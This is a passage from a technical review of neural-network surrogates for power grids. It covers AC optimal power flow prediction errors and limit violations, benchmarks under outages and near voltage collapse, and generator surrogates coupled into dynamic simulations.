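*Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* reports both signed and absolute average cost gaps for DeepOPF-V, a network that predicts voltages, on a 30-bus grid. The signed gap was −0.025%, but the absolute gap was 2.4%, and the violation rates for active and reactive generator limits were 11% and 15%. A newer network cut the mean squared error in voltage magnitude by a factor of about 100 and the absolute cost gap to 0.15%, but its violation rates were still 10% and 17%. The rates probably stayed high because the cheapest dispatch holds many generators exactly at a limit, where even a tiny error can push the output past it, and a violation rate counts every breach regardless of size.

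The share of predictions counted as feasible depends heavily on the tolerance. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), no prediction from four AC dispatch surrogates satisfied both the equations and the limits to within 10⁻⁶.

### From 1,000 to 35,000 training cases

A separate experiment on the 118-bus grid varied the number of training cases but kept the same test set. The table shows the prediction error for AC optimal power flow, along with the plain network's average worst breach of a reactive-power limit.

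| Training cases | Linear regression | Plain network | KKT conditions | Adaptive multipliers | Plain network's reactive breach (MVAr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.615% | 1.286% | 2.443% | 2.082% | 9.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.529% | 0.535% | 1.404% | 2.336% | 7.4 |
| 12,000 | 0.515% | 0.287% | 0.594% | 1.163% | 5.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.514% | 0.217% | 0.479% | 0.568% | 8.7 |
| 30,000 | 0.515% | 0.173% | 0.403% | 0.462% | 4.8 |
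| 35,000 | 0.515% | 0.216% | 0.306% | 0.472% | 5.6 |

With 1,000 cases, linear regression had less than half the error of any neural network. It fits only 199 coefficients for each output, so 1,000 cases are nearly enough to estimate them, and more data cannot remove the error from approximating a curved relationship with a straight line. The plain network matched linear regression at about 5,000 cases. The physics-informed networks needed more data on this problem. The KKT network began to beat linear regression between 12,000 and 20,000 cases, and the multiplier network between 20,000 and 30,000.

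They were no better at satisfying constraints either. With 1,000 cases, linear regression, the plain network and the multiplier network all had violation scores of about 0.13, and the KKT network scored 0.26. The DC results were slightly more favourable to the physics-informed networks. With 1,000 cases, the KKT network's error was 1.4%, compared with 1.8% for the plain network, but linear regression was still the most accurate at 1.0%.

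As the training set grew from 1,000 to 35,000 cases, the plain network's error fell by 83%, but its violations of reactive power limits fell by only 43%, and unsteadily. At 35,000 cases, reactive power was the largest part of the violation score for every method tested. The training loss covers active power and generator voltages, while reactive power is computed from the power-flow equations and is very sensitive to small voltage errors.

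An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow*, found an even flatter trend. Increasing the data from 100 to 40,000 cases reduced the plain network's reactive breach only from 31 to 26 MVAr. The study also found a much larger benefit from adding a physics penalty. With 1,000 cases and a short training run, the penalty cut the reactive breach from 38 to 6 MVAr, while the error in active power rose from 3.2% to 4.0%.

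The two studies disagree mainly because their unpenalised networks performed differently. With 10,000 cases on a 118-bus grid, the unpenalised network breached reactive-power limits by 25 MVAr in the earlier study and by 5.5 MVAr in the benchmark, where a similar penalty reduced the breach only to 4.0 MVAr. The measured benefit of a penalty can therefore depend on how well the network performs without it.

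### The heavy-load test

The benchmark's heavy-load test uses a stressed version of the 118-bus grid. *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019) created such cases by increasing active demand proportionally across the grid until line limits became binding. The networks had trained only on normal conditions and received no further training. The table gives average AC results.

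| Method | Error, normal load | Error, heavy load | Slack generator outside its limits (MW) | Worst line overload | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.518% | 100.550% | 1,182 | 338% | −20.3% |
| Plain network | 0.306% | 87.063% | 1,725 | 124% | −25.5% |
| Fixed penalty | 1.088% | 69.080% | 3,563 | 257% | −24.7% |
| Adaptive multipliers | 1.341% | 77.380% | 2,498 | 168% | −27.6% |
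| KKT conditions | 0.669% | 90.142% | 1,021 | 167% | −28.8% |
| Feasibility recovery | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0 | 0% | 0.0% |

All of these predictions would need correction before use. The slack generator made up differences of more than 1,000 MW, and the dispatches looked 20–29% cheaper than the optimum only because they violated limits. For the graph network, the power flow failed to converge in every case. Physics-informed losses did not prevent the failure. Only feasibility recovery and, for DC, the projection kept violations low, and both calculate a new dispatch for each case using the new limits.

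### Limits the networks never received

The researchers conclude that the networks mostly learned correlations in the training data rather than the physics of power flow. The heavy-load test is weak evidence for this, because it changes more than the load. *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* describes updating other data, such as generator capabilities and cost functions, after raising demand. Most of the networks receive only the loads. Suppose the cheap generator's limit in the two-generator example drops from 80 to 60 MW. For a demand of 100 MW, the best dispatch changes from 80 and 20 to 60 and 40, but a network that receives only the demand will still return 80 and 20, even if it has learned the physics perfectly.

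One sign of this in the DC results is that five separately trained networks broke a generator limit by the same average amount, 206 MW. Prediction errors would be unlikely to match like that. More likely, each network kept one generator within its old limits, which were 206 MW outside the new ones.

The pipeline also leaves most of the physics to the Newton-Raphson solver. The AC network has to learn which settings an optimiser would choose, so a bad dispatch is weak evidence of how well the network could have calculated a power flow.

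A milder test in the same benchmark isolates the effect of load better because it keeps the original limits while roughly doubling the standard deviation of the loads, to 25%. On the AC problem, the plain network's violation score rose from 0.076 to 0.251. The fixed penalty did somewhat better, at 0.191, but adaptive multipliers scored 0.258 and the KKT network 0.400. All three of these methods had larger prediction errors than the plain network.

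On the DC problem, the network with the fixed penalty scored 0.022, compared with 0.099 for the plain network. But three-quarters of the plain network's score came from generator limits, which this penalty does not cover, so the advantage probably comes from an output layer that keeps each generator within its permitted range. The penalty does target line overloads, and the average worst overload was 2.2% with it and 2.5% for the plain network.

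The methods might also have done better with more tuning. The benchmark uses a common training set-up instead of searching for each method's best settings, and its researchers had to modify the label-free method because the original failed when they tried to reproduce it. Even the plain network improved when they changed its size. With 12,000 AC cases, its error fell from 0.287% to 0.206%, slightly below the standard version's error with 35,000.

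A better-tuned penalty can work well in familiar conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning*, Li, Dey and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network with 671 million parameters on 192,000 cases for a 2,000-bus grid. Adding adaptive multipliers and a quadratic penalty reduced total violations by a factor of 19, but training took 2.4 times as long and prediction loss rose by 32%. Power imbalances fell most, by factors of 24 for active power and 18 for reactive power, while line-limit violations fell by a factor of about 8.

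These violations are in the network's direct output. In the benchmark's pipeline, a power flow would remove the imbalances, so the improvement in line flows matters more there. Li and colleagues also trained smaller networks for eight grids of 30 to 10,000 buses. When the number of buses grew tenfold, the violation per bus grew by a factor of about 16 without the penalty and 3 with it, but line-limit violations grew almost as fast with the penalty as without it. Substantial violations remained on the largest grids, and the study did not test heavier loads than those in training.

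In *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) tested heavy load on a 14-bus grid. They trained their networks on loads within 10% of normal. To check feasibility, they ran a power flow on each predicted dispatch and allowed small tolerances, such as 0.001 per unit for voltage. Under normal conditions, at least 99.6% of each method's dispatches were feasible. Under heavy load, the share was 0% for a physics-informed network, 79.2% for DeepOPF, which predicts some variables and reconstructs the rest, and 99.9% for FSNet, which reduces violations after the prediction. In earlier work, they found that adding stressed cases to the training data did not reliably restore feasibility.

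These studies show that a physics loss can make predictions fit the equations and limits used in training. They give no good evidence that the neural network learns rules it can apply to unfamiliar conditions. If the limits change, the network needs the new ones as inputs, or a later calculation has to apply them.

### The price of optimising online

Feasibility recovery kept violations low in the benchmark, but every AC test case triggered it, even under normal load. The table compares the time per case, in milliseconds, for feasibility recovery, the plain network and a conventional solver.

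| Grid | Plain network with power flow | Feasibility recovery | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 10 | 233 | 67 |
| 118 buses | 11 | 564 | 433 |
| 300 buses | 18 | 1,553 | 14,093 |

On the two smaller grids, solving the problem from scratch would have been faster than recovery. On the 300-bus grid, recovery was nine times as fast as the conventional solver, but that solver's time is unusually long. *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* reports less than one second for a 300-bus AC case of the same kind.

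Recovery also failed in 10.8% of the 300-bus cases, and the benchmark then kept the uncorrected dispatch. Those failures can account for all the remaining violations, since 10.8% of the underlying network's score of 0.686 is 0.074, the score after recovery. In the other cases, the accuracy comes from the optimiser, so it is not evidence that the network generalised.

Projection is much faster but does not minimise cost. On the DC version of the heavy-load test, it took 7 milliseconds and removed all violations, but its dispatches cost 3.8% more than the optimum. *Loop-OPF* (2026) instead builds the steps of an optimisation method into the neural network's layers. For DC optimal power flow, the result is optimal and feasible if those steps converge.

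For AC grids, Afrin and Ardakanian propose a correction that needs only power flows. It runs a power flow on the predicted dispatch, adds up the limit violations, and uses the Jacobian to calculate how each generator setting affects that total. It then adjusts the settings and repeats, up to 40 times. The correction made every dispatch from all three methods feasible, under heavy load and in three other unfamiliar conditions. It raised the physics-informed network's average time from 29 to 68 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for a conventional optimiser.

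The correction does not take cost into account, although the corrected dispatches were only 1–10% more expensive than the best the optimiser found from five starting points. It can also fail if a power flow does not converge or the 40 attempts run out. Neither happened on the 14-bus grid, but Afrin and Ardakanian have not tested the correction on a larger grid.

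## Power-flow surrogates under outages, near voltage collapse and on unfamiliar grids

Power flow shows more clearly than dispatch whether a neural network has learned physics, because no cost or operating limit affects the answer. The broadest such test is PF∆, a benchmark that Rivera and colleagues at MIT released in 2025. It contains 859,800 solved cases for six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, with up to two generators or lines out of service. Some of the cases are at the loading limit.

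### Building cases up to the limit

For each ordinary case, Rivera and colleagues draw loads from across the range for which a dispatch exists, rather than only within 20% of normal. They also shuffle the generators' costs so that the optimiser sets their outputs differently each time.

Newton-Raphson is unreliable near the limit, so limit cases need another method. Continuation power flow treats the load as one more unknown. It starts from a solved case and raises all injections together:

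injection = base + λ (target − base)

The target is 2.5 times the base. From each solved point, the method steps along the tangent to the curve of solutions, then uses Newton's method to return to the curve. In the two-bus grid, the curve bends back towards the low-voltage solutions at a load of 1.0. Solving for the voltage at a load of 0.992 is difficult so close to the bend, but solving for the load at a voltage of 0.75 is easy and gives 0.992. The state at the bend becomes the limit case, and the four points before it serve as extra training cases.

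The benchmark scores a model by the power imbalance √(ΔP² + ΔQ²) at each bus, which avoids penalising valid solutions that differ from the stored one. But low-voltage solutions that no operator could use can also score well, and near voltage collapse a prediction can have a small imbalance and still have a large voltage error. Rivera and colleagues therefore also report the range of predicted voltages, angles and generator outputs.

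The study tested three graph neural networks, each tuned and then trained three times. PowerFlowNet learns only from labels, and GraphNeuralSolver learns only from the power imbalance. CANOS-PF, adapted from a dispatch model, combines labels with a penalty on power imbalances and wrong line flows.

### What training on outages adds

The table gives the mean imbalance on the 118-bus grid in MVA. The average power at a bus is about 90 MVA.

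| Model | Outages in training | Training cases | No outage | One outage | Two outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOS-PF | None | 54,000 | 2.7 | 70 | 56 |
| CANOS-PF | Up to one | 54,000 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| CANOS-PF | Up to two | 54,000 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| CANOS-PF | Up to two | 18,000 | 9.0 | 12 | 13 |
| GraphNeuralSolver | None | 54,000 | 53 | 68 | 71 |
| GraphNeuralSolver | Up to one | 54,000 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
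| GraphNeuralSolver | Up to two | 54,000 | 35 | 38 | 39 |
| GraphNeuralSolver | Up to two | 18,000 | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| PowerFlowNet | None | 54,000 | 32 | 52 | 53 |
| PowerFlowNet | Up to one | 54,000 | 32 | 40 | 44 |
| PowerFlowNet | Up to two | 54,000 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| PowerFlowNet | Up to two | 18,000 | 41 | 49 | 51 |

When CANOS-PF was trained only on the intact grid, a single outage made its imbalance 26 times as large. Replacing half of the training cases with single outages cut that imbalance from 70 to 5.9 MVA. It also cut the imbalance after two outages from 56 to 7.7 MVA, although the model had not been trained on double outages. Adding double outages to the training data brought little further improvement.

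Rivera and colleagues conclude that varied topology may matter more than the number of samples. The CANOS-PF results support this, since training on 18,000 cases with varied topology gave a much smaller imbalance after two outages than training on 54,000 cases from the intact grid. The two training sets worked about equally well for PowerFlowNet, and the larger intact set worked better for GraphNeuralSolver, though its results varied widely between runs. Even the smaller set is large for a low-data setting.

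*GENCO* describes a newer network of the same name, from IBM Research, Hydro-Québec and others. The network calculates the imbalance in its provisional answer after each round of message passing and uses it in the next. With the same 54,000 varied cases, its mean imbalance was 0.27 MVA with no outage and 0.58 MVA with two outages, about a tenth of CANOS-PF's. When Newton-Raphson converges, it leaves an imbalance of about 0.0004 MVA, or four millionths per unit, so GENCO's imbalance with no outage is roughly 700 times as large.

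GENCO also outperformed the DC approximation with many more outages than it was trained on. Its training cases, on a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, had at most two components out. Its median imbalance, relative to the power at each bus, was lower than the DC approximation's by a factor of 2.85 after one outage and 1.5 after 20. The outages were spread at random over a large grid, so most were probably far apart and acted locally like single outages. A storm that disconnects 20 neighbouring lines would be a harder test.

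Rahman and colleagues avoid training on outages by treating an outage as a change in the power injected into the intact grid. Suppose one of the two parallel lines in the two-bus grid fails at a load of 0.4. A surrogate of the intact grid first predicts the state for 0.4, in which the failed line would have carried 0.2. Adding this flow to the actual load gives the next input, 0.6. Repeating the step gives 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775, approaching 0.8, where the intact grid has a voltage of 0.894, the correct voltage after the outage. The surrogate must therefore be accurate at twice the actual load. For an actual load of 0.6, the inputs soon exceed 1.0, where the intact grid has no solution.

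### New and longer lines

Published tests usually remove lines, but grids also gain them. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, tested a version of GENCO fine-tuned on the 118-bus grid. Removing lines increased the power imbalance in its predictions near the change by a factor of up to 5.5, and adding a line increased it by a factor of up to 20, though it stayed below that of the DC approximation. More fine-tuning data reduced the imbalance on the original grid, but stopped helping on the modified grid beyond 10,000 cases.

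A surrogate trained only on the intact grid and its line outages must extrapolate when a line is added. In the two-bus grid, the susceptance between the buses is 2 with both parallel lines in service and 1 after an outage, while a third line would raise it to 3. Jolotia and Pareek show that, for any grid in the DC approximation, no weighted average of the intact grid and its outages reproduces the grid with an added line. The argument is only indicative for AC power flow.

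They also lengthened 12 lines, which raises their resistance and reactance in proportion. GENCO's training had varied these values by only 20%. At the original lengths, the DC approximation's angle error was 7.6 times the fine-tuned network's. At five times the length, the two errors were about equal, and at ten times the length, the network's error was 16.3 degrees, more than twice the DC approximation's. A wrong line parameter in the operator's records would give the network the same kind of unfamiliar input.

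### At the loading limit

Every model in PF∆ did much worse on limit cases. The next table shows the mean imbalance on the 118-bus grid, in MVA, for each training mix. "Ordinary" refers to test cases without outages, and "near-limit" to the points just before the limit.

| Training mix | CANOS-PF: ordinary | CANOS-PF: limit | GraphNeuralSolver: ordinary | GraphNeuralSolver: limit | PowerFlowNet: ordinary | PowerFlowNet: limit |
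|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases only | 4.0 | 72 | 35 | 77 | 34 | 110 |
| 10% limit | 16 | 80 | 35 | 66 | 45 | 130 |
| 10% limit, 40% near-limit | 12 | 43 | 40 | 64 | 56 | 120 |
| 20% limit, 80% near-limit | 45 | 37 | 63 | 70 | 120 | 110 |

PowerFlowNet's imbalance on limit cases stayed above 100 MVA even after training only on stressed cases. The two models with a physics term did better, and Rivera and colleagues suggest that this term may be the reason. But the three networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the term's effect.

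CANOS-PF shows the trade-off most clearly. Training only on stressed cases halved its imbalance at the limit but made it 11 times as large in ordinary conditions. A mix with 40% near-limit cases was a better compromise, although it still tripled the imbalance in ordinary conditions. Adding only limit cases increased the imbalance in both conditions, but the change at the limit was within the variation between runs.

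Individual errors can also be much larger than the averages. When models trained on ordinary cases were tested on limit cases, the worst imbalance at any bus was about 4,000 MVA for CANOS-PF and 1,900 MVA for GraphNeuralSolver. GENCO had the lowest mean imbalance in the limit cases, 22 MVA, but *GENCO* reports that the model's worst imbalance was larger than GraphNeuralSolver's.

Jolotia and Pareek followed one weak bus as the load rose. GENCO's training loads went up to about 1.25 times normal, while the voltage-collapse limit lay between 2.45 and 3.43 times normal. Inside the training range, the fine-tuned network's predictions matched the true voltage closely. Beyond it, the predicted voltage fell much more slowly than the real one, so an operator relying on the prediction would see a healthy voltage as the grid approached collapse. At the limit, both the voltage error and the imbalance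 were two to three orders of magnitude larger than inside the training range.

### When the conventional solver fails

Newton-Raphson also failed on many of this benchmark's test cases, although all of them have a solution. From a flat start, it converged on 65.7% of the 118-bus cases, 43.4% of the 500-bus cases and none of the 2,000-bus cases. Only 600 of the 6,600 test cases for each of the two smaller grids are limit cases, so they can't explain most of the failures there.

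According to *Learning Warm-Start Points for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019), operators generally start from the previous solution, a flat start or the solution of a simplified problem. A flat start uses no information about the grid's present state. For an outage check, operators already have the solved state of the intact grid. Its voltages and angles follow the right overall pattern, so the solver only has to adjust them for the outage.

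Even a rough estimate of the starting point can be enough for Newton-Raphson to converge. Cheng and Dinavahi (2026), in *Symbolic Direct Construction of Augmented Systems for Levenberg–Marquardt Power Flow*, tested three snapshots of the French grid with about 6,500 buses each. Newton-Raphson failed on all three from a flat start. When it started from the angles of a DC solution, it converged in six to eight iterations, and it kept converging at every load they tested up to the limit. Since the equations had a solution, the flat-start failures were due to the starting point.

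Convergence also depends on solver settings and the choice of test cases. Suri and colleagues found that a flat start took four iterations on each of 50 ordinary 118-bus cases. Bose and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations on limit cases from PF∆, and a flat start solved all 30 cases on both the 118-bus and 500-bus grids, averaging 18.5 and 15.2 iterations respectively. The lower convergence rates in the original study may be partly due to a lower cap on iterations.

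On the 2,000-bus grid, however, the solver failed on all 30 limit cases from both flat and DC starts, but solved all of them from a neural network's starting points. Bose and colleagues did not test starting from an earlier solution, which would be the fairest comparison. Even that is not always enough. In *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024), many disturbances on a 2,000-bus grid were hard to solve from the voltages before the disturbance, and a learned starting point made the solver up to five times as fast.

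### Measured speed

Rivera and colleagues report that the fastest network, PowerFlowNet, was about five times as fast as Newton-Raphson. Its mean imbalance on the 118-bus grid was over 30 MVA. The table gives the time per case in milliseconds. The networks ran on a GPU and the Newton-Raphson solver on a CPU.

| Grid and outages | PowerFlowNet | CANOS-PF | GraphNeuralSolver | Newton-Raphson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
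| 57 buses, none | 6.6 | 37 | 51 | 9.5 |
| 118 buses, none | 6.4 | 36 | 48 | 42 |
| 118 buses, two | 6.4 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| 500 buses, none | 7.4 | 51 | 65 | 120 |
| 500 buses, two | 7.3 | 51 | 65 | 21 |

CANOS-PF, the most accurate of the three, was slower than the solver in three of these five rows. The solver's times include only the cases on which it converged. They also vary up to sixfold between test sets for the same grid, and the study does not explain why, so the speed ratios are rough.

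*GENCO* makes a fairer comparison by letting the solver use many processor cores at once. The smallest version of the network was 0.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Newton-Raphson on grids of up to 500 buses, and *GENCO* recommends the conventional solver for grids of that size. On grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, the network was 28 to 29 times as fast. Part of this jump may be due to the study using a different implementation of the solver above 500 buses. For comparison, the solver that Cheng and Dinavahi used took 30 to 40 milliseconds per French snapshot on a desktop processor.

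### Grids absent from training

None of these models transferred well to a grid of a different size. After training on the 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF had a mean imbalance of 170 MVA on the 57-bus grid and 2,300 MVA on the 500-bus grid. GENCO's mean imbalances were 49 and 870 MVA, the latter about 14 times the average power at a bus.

*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to improve transfer to the 500-bus grid. The researchers trained CANOS-PF, PowerFlowNet and GraphConv, a simpler network that ignores line parameters, on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses. Using power imbalance as the only training loss helped PowerFlowNet and GraphConv, which normally learn only from labels. It did not help CANOS-PF, probably because its usual loss already penalises imbalance. This is better evidence for the value of a physics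 term than the comparison in PF∆, because each network's architecture stayed the same.

The largest improvement came from multiplying each line's parameters by a random factor during training. PF∆ keeps these parameters fixed, so a network can fit the few values it encounters instead of learning how power flow depends on them. The loss needs no labels, so the altered cases did not have to be solved again. With a standard deviation of 10%, this cut CANOS-PF's mean imbalance on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% after training on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% after training on all three. It did not significantly improve GraphConv, which does not receive the line parameters.

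Other kinds of variety helped less. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone. Removing two more random components from each case gave inconsistent results, perhaps because some of the altered cases had no solution.

Networks trained on the 500-bus grid still had a lower mean imbalance. Sanghi and colleagues did not tune those networks for that grid, and tuning may widen the gap. The worst imbalance at a single bus was up to 45 times the mean, reaching 775 per unit in one setting where the mean was 17. CANOS-PF with altered line parameters had a worst imbalance close to that of the version trained on the 500-bus grid.

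Pretraining on many more grids has not solved the problem. GENCO's pretrained version learned from 100 subgrids of 100 to 1,000 buses. Without further training, its mean active imbalance on the 118-bus grid was 11.07 MW, compared with 2.30 MW for the DC approximation, and Jolotia and Pareek found it worse than the DC approximation on every grid they tried. Similarity to the training grids did not guarantee accuracy either. LUMINA, a dispatch model, was five times as accurate as DC optimal power flow on a grid from its training set, but its error was 17 times that of DC optimal power flow on an unseen grid that lay within its training range on all five properties Jolotia and Pareek compared, including size.

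Pretraining reduces the data needed for a new grid. With 1,000 solved cases from the 118-bus grid, the pretrained GENCO reached 1.93 MW, compared with 3.81 MW for a network trained from scratch. At 250,000 cases, training from scratch was better.

The developers also tested GENCO on recorded snapshots of Hydro-Québec's transmission grid, after pretraining it on synthetic cases for the same grid. Fine-tuning on 15,000 snapshots, most of a year of half-hourly data, brought the mean active-power imbalance to 3.36 MW, compared with 21.1 MW for a network trained on the snapshots alone. The DC approximation, which needs no training but gives no voltage magnitudes, had an imbalance of 2.90 MW.

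## Surrogates of generators inside a dynamic simulation

Unlike power flow, a dynamic simulation computes how the grid changes over time, usually in the first seconds after a fault, an outage or a sudden change in load. In much recent work, a neural network replaces the equations of one generator while a conventional solver handles the rest of the grid, and the two exchange results at every time step. An error in the neural network's output can therefore affect its later inputs, which does not happen when a surrogate computes a single power flow.

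### The swing equation

The rotor of a synchronous generator turns in step with the grid. The rotor angle δ measures how far it runs ahead of the grid's voltage, and ω is the rate at which δ changes, so ω is zero when the rotor turns at exactly grid speed. Kang, Kim and Yun (2026), in *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models*, give the equations for one generator connected to an infinite bus, a grid so large that its voltage and frequency never change:

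dδ/dt = ω

M dω/dt = Pₘ − (E V∞ / X) sin δ − D ω

M is the inertia constant, Pₘ the mechanical power from the turbine and D the damping coefficient. E is the generator's internal voltage, V∞ the voltage of the infinite bus and X the reactance between them. The sine term is the electrical power that the generator delivers. The two lines together are the swing equation, in which the rotor behaves like a mass on a spring. If the turbine supplies more power than the generator delivers, the rotor speeds up, δ grows and the electrical power rises until it pulls the rotor back.

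With Pₘ = 0.5 and E V∞ / X = 1.0, the rotor rests at 30 degrees. If an outage raises the reactance so that E V∞ / X drops to 0.55, a power flow gives a new resting point at 65 degrees and shows no problem. But the rotor is still at 30 degrees and speeds up on its way to the new point. Without damping, it overshoots so far that the electrical power falls below 0.5 again, and it does not return to 65 degrees.

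Each generator in a grid has its own differential equations, and the network equations link the generators' currents and voltages at every instant. Solvers advance in short time steps, often with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the rates of change at the start and end of each step. The values at the end are unknown, so a Newton-Raphson solver finds them together with the network voltages. Shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing time.

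### Learning one machine's trajectory

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Power Systems* (Misyris, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced a network that predicts the rotor angle from the mechanical power and the time. Automatic differentiation of the output gives the rotor's speed and acceleration, so the training routine can compute the residual of the swing equation at any power and time. The paper reported that the network made predictions up to 87 times as fast as conventional methods.

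*Modal–Augmented Chebyshev Physics–Informed Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Power Systems* (Nosrati, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) repeated this benchmark with 40 labelled points and 8,000 collocation points over 20 seconds. Eight of the labels give the starting angle, and the others lie on the trajectories for the lowest and highest mechanical power. No label gives the starting speed.

That omission caused errors in one type of network, which used trainable polynomials in place of a fixed nonlinear function. It reached the lowest training loss of all the networks but had the largest prediction error, 3.1% in angle. Its starting speed was wrong by up to 0.098 radians per second, when the correct value was 0.1. The network had learned a trajectory that satisfies the swing equation but starts from a different state.

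Nosrati and colleagues fixed this with a hard constraint. They started from the exact solution of the linearised swing equation and had the network learn only a correction, multiplied by (t/T)², where T is the 20-second horizon. This factor and its slope are both zero at t = 0, so the initial angle and speed are always right. The error fell to 0.29%, from 1.59% for a standard physics-informed network. Adding labels barely helped the standard network, because the labels all came from the same two extreme trajectories and gave it little information about the cases in between.

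### Extrapolation and control on a single machine

Kang and colleagues compared three ways of modelling such a machine. The purely data-driven model is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), in which a network learns the rates of change from recorded trajectories and a solver integrates them over time. The soft-constrained model is a physics-informed network that returns the state at a given time. The hard-constrained model puts the swing equation inside a differentiable solver and learns only M and D.

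In the prediction test, the first two models trained on the first 10 seconds and predicted all 20. The table gives average relative errors over ten runs.

| Machine | Model | Angle error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well damped | Neural ODE | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Well damped | Physics-informed network | 2.1% | 13% |
| Lightly damped | Neural ODE | 4.3% | 12% |
| Lightly damped | Physics-informed network | 27% | 120% |

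An error of 120% is worse than the error from predicting a speed of zero throughout. Still, the test provides little evidence about whether physics helps. The physics-informed network takes time as its input, and its training covered no times after 10 seconds. The neural ODE takes the state as its input, and a damped oscillation keeps returning to states similar to earlier ones, so its inputs stayed close to those in its training data. The physics-informed network also trained only on the equations and the starting state, without recorded trajectories.

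The hard-constrained model did not always estimate M and D most accurately. Without noise, its error in M was 0.002%, compared with 0.17% for the physics-informed network. With 5% noise, its error in D rose to 23%, compared with 2.4% for the physics-informed network. Damping has a weak effect on the motion, so noise easily hides it.

The control test used a linear quadratic regulator, which computes its feedback gains from the linearised equations. With the hard-constrained model's estimates from the noisy data, the controlled motion differed from that under the ideal controller by 0.3% in angle and 2.8% in speed. On a machine with other parameters, the neural ODE's two linearised matrices were wrong by 3.26% and 3.92%, but the resulting gains differed from the ideal ones by only 0.36%. Kang and colleagues do not claim that this holds generally, and the test was easy because the chosen cost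 weights largely determine the gain on the angle. That gain was 9.61, and a model that left out the restoring force altogether would have given 10. The physics-informed network was left out of the test because a trajectory as a function of time does not provide the linearised matrices.

### Placing the network in a simulator

A physics-informed network can avoid the time limit if it learns a single short step from any starting state and the solver applies it repeatedly. Stiasny, Chatzivasileiadis and Zhang (2023), in *PINNSim*, built a simulator with a separate network for each component. Ventura Nadal, Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, kept the conventional simulator and replaced the trapezoidal rule for selected machines only:

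x_next = x + h · N(h, x, V, V_next)

N is the trained network, h is the time step, x is the machine's state, and V and V_next are its terminal voltages at the start and end of the step. The formula has the same inputs as the trapezoidal rule, so the Newton-Raphson solver can use either.

When a neural network replaced one of the three machines and the steps were 8 milliseconds long, errors after ten seconds were 5 to 10 times smaller than with the trapezoidal rule alone. With 40-millisecond steps, both versions diverged from the true trajectory within two seconds, though the version with the neural network diverged more slowly. With very short steps, the trapezoidal rule alone was more accurate.

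These results concern accuracy at a given step size, and any speedup would have to come from taking longer steps. Making one component faster to evaluate may save little time. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a different kind of coupled simulation, in which the replaced routine took 16.9% of the running time. Even an instantaneous surrogate could have made that whole run only 1.2 times as fast.

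The network was trained on terminal voltages between 0.97 and 1.03 per unit, and the starting states for the tests came from the same ranges as the training data. The disturbances were changes in load and turbine torque. A nearby short circuit would push the voltage far below 0.97.

### How an error returns as an input

The surrogate's own errors can also move the voltage outside the trained range. In an example with invented numbers, a surrogate with the same trained range returns a current that is 0.010 too low whenever its inputs are correct. The true voltage stays at 0.980, and the grid is weak enough that an error in current changes the voltage by half as much.

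In the first step, the current is 0.010 too low, and the network equations give a voltage of 0.975. In the second step, the surrogate makes its usual error of 0.010. The slightly wrong state from the first step adds another 0.010, and the low voltage adds 0.005. The current is now 0.025 too low, and the voltage falls to 0.9675. The third step therefore starts outside the trained range, where the surrogate's usual error no longer applies.

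On a stronger grid, where the voltage changes by only a tenth of the error in current, the same surrogate would give 0.979 and then 0.978, and its inputs would stay in range.

Damping and the restoring force can shrink errors, so errors do not have to grow. In *Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events* (2026), a physics-informed network for a whole system received its own predictions as inputs and stayed close to the conventional solution for the entire run. In *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026), Qu, Tao and colleagues warn of false oscillations and drift in inverter surrogates. An error that grows by 1% per step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Qu, Tao and colleagues add a training penalty wherever a small error would grow from one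 step to the next, but the penalty covers only the inverter's own dynamics, not errors that feed back through the grid's voltages.

### The same error on a strong and a weak grid

Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, derive how accurate a surrogate must be for use in a given simulator. If the error in the quantities it passes to the simulator, such as its current, never exceeds ε, then the combined error in the states and voltages after a time T is at most:

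[K + (1 + K′) L K Φ] ε

K and K′ describe how strongly the network voltages react to errors in the current and in the states. L describes how strongly the voltages affect the states' rates of change. Φ = (e^(αT) − 1)/α measures how errors build up over time T, where α is their growth rate. If α were 1 per second, Φ would be 1.7 after one second and about 3,000 after eight, while if α were −1 per second, Φ would never exceed 1. Dividing the largest acceptable deviation by the bracketed term gives the largest acceptable ε.

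The formula is hard to apply to a trained surrogate. The limit ε must hold while the surrogate runs in the simulator, so testing the surrogate with correct inputs does not show that the limit holds. The derivation also assumes that all states follow the true differential equations, but a surrogate's own states follow them only approximately. Ellinas and colleagues do not calculate the acceptable ε for their trained networks.

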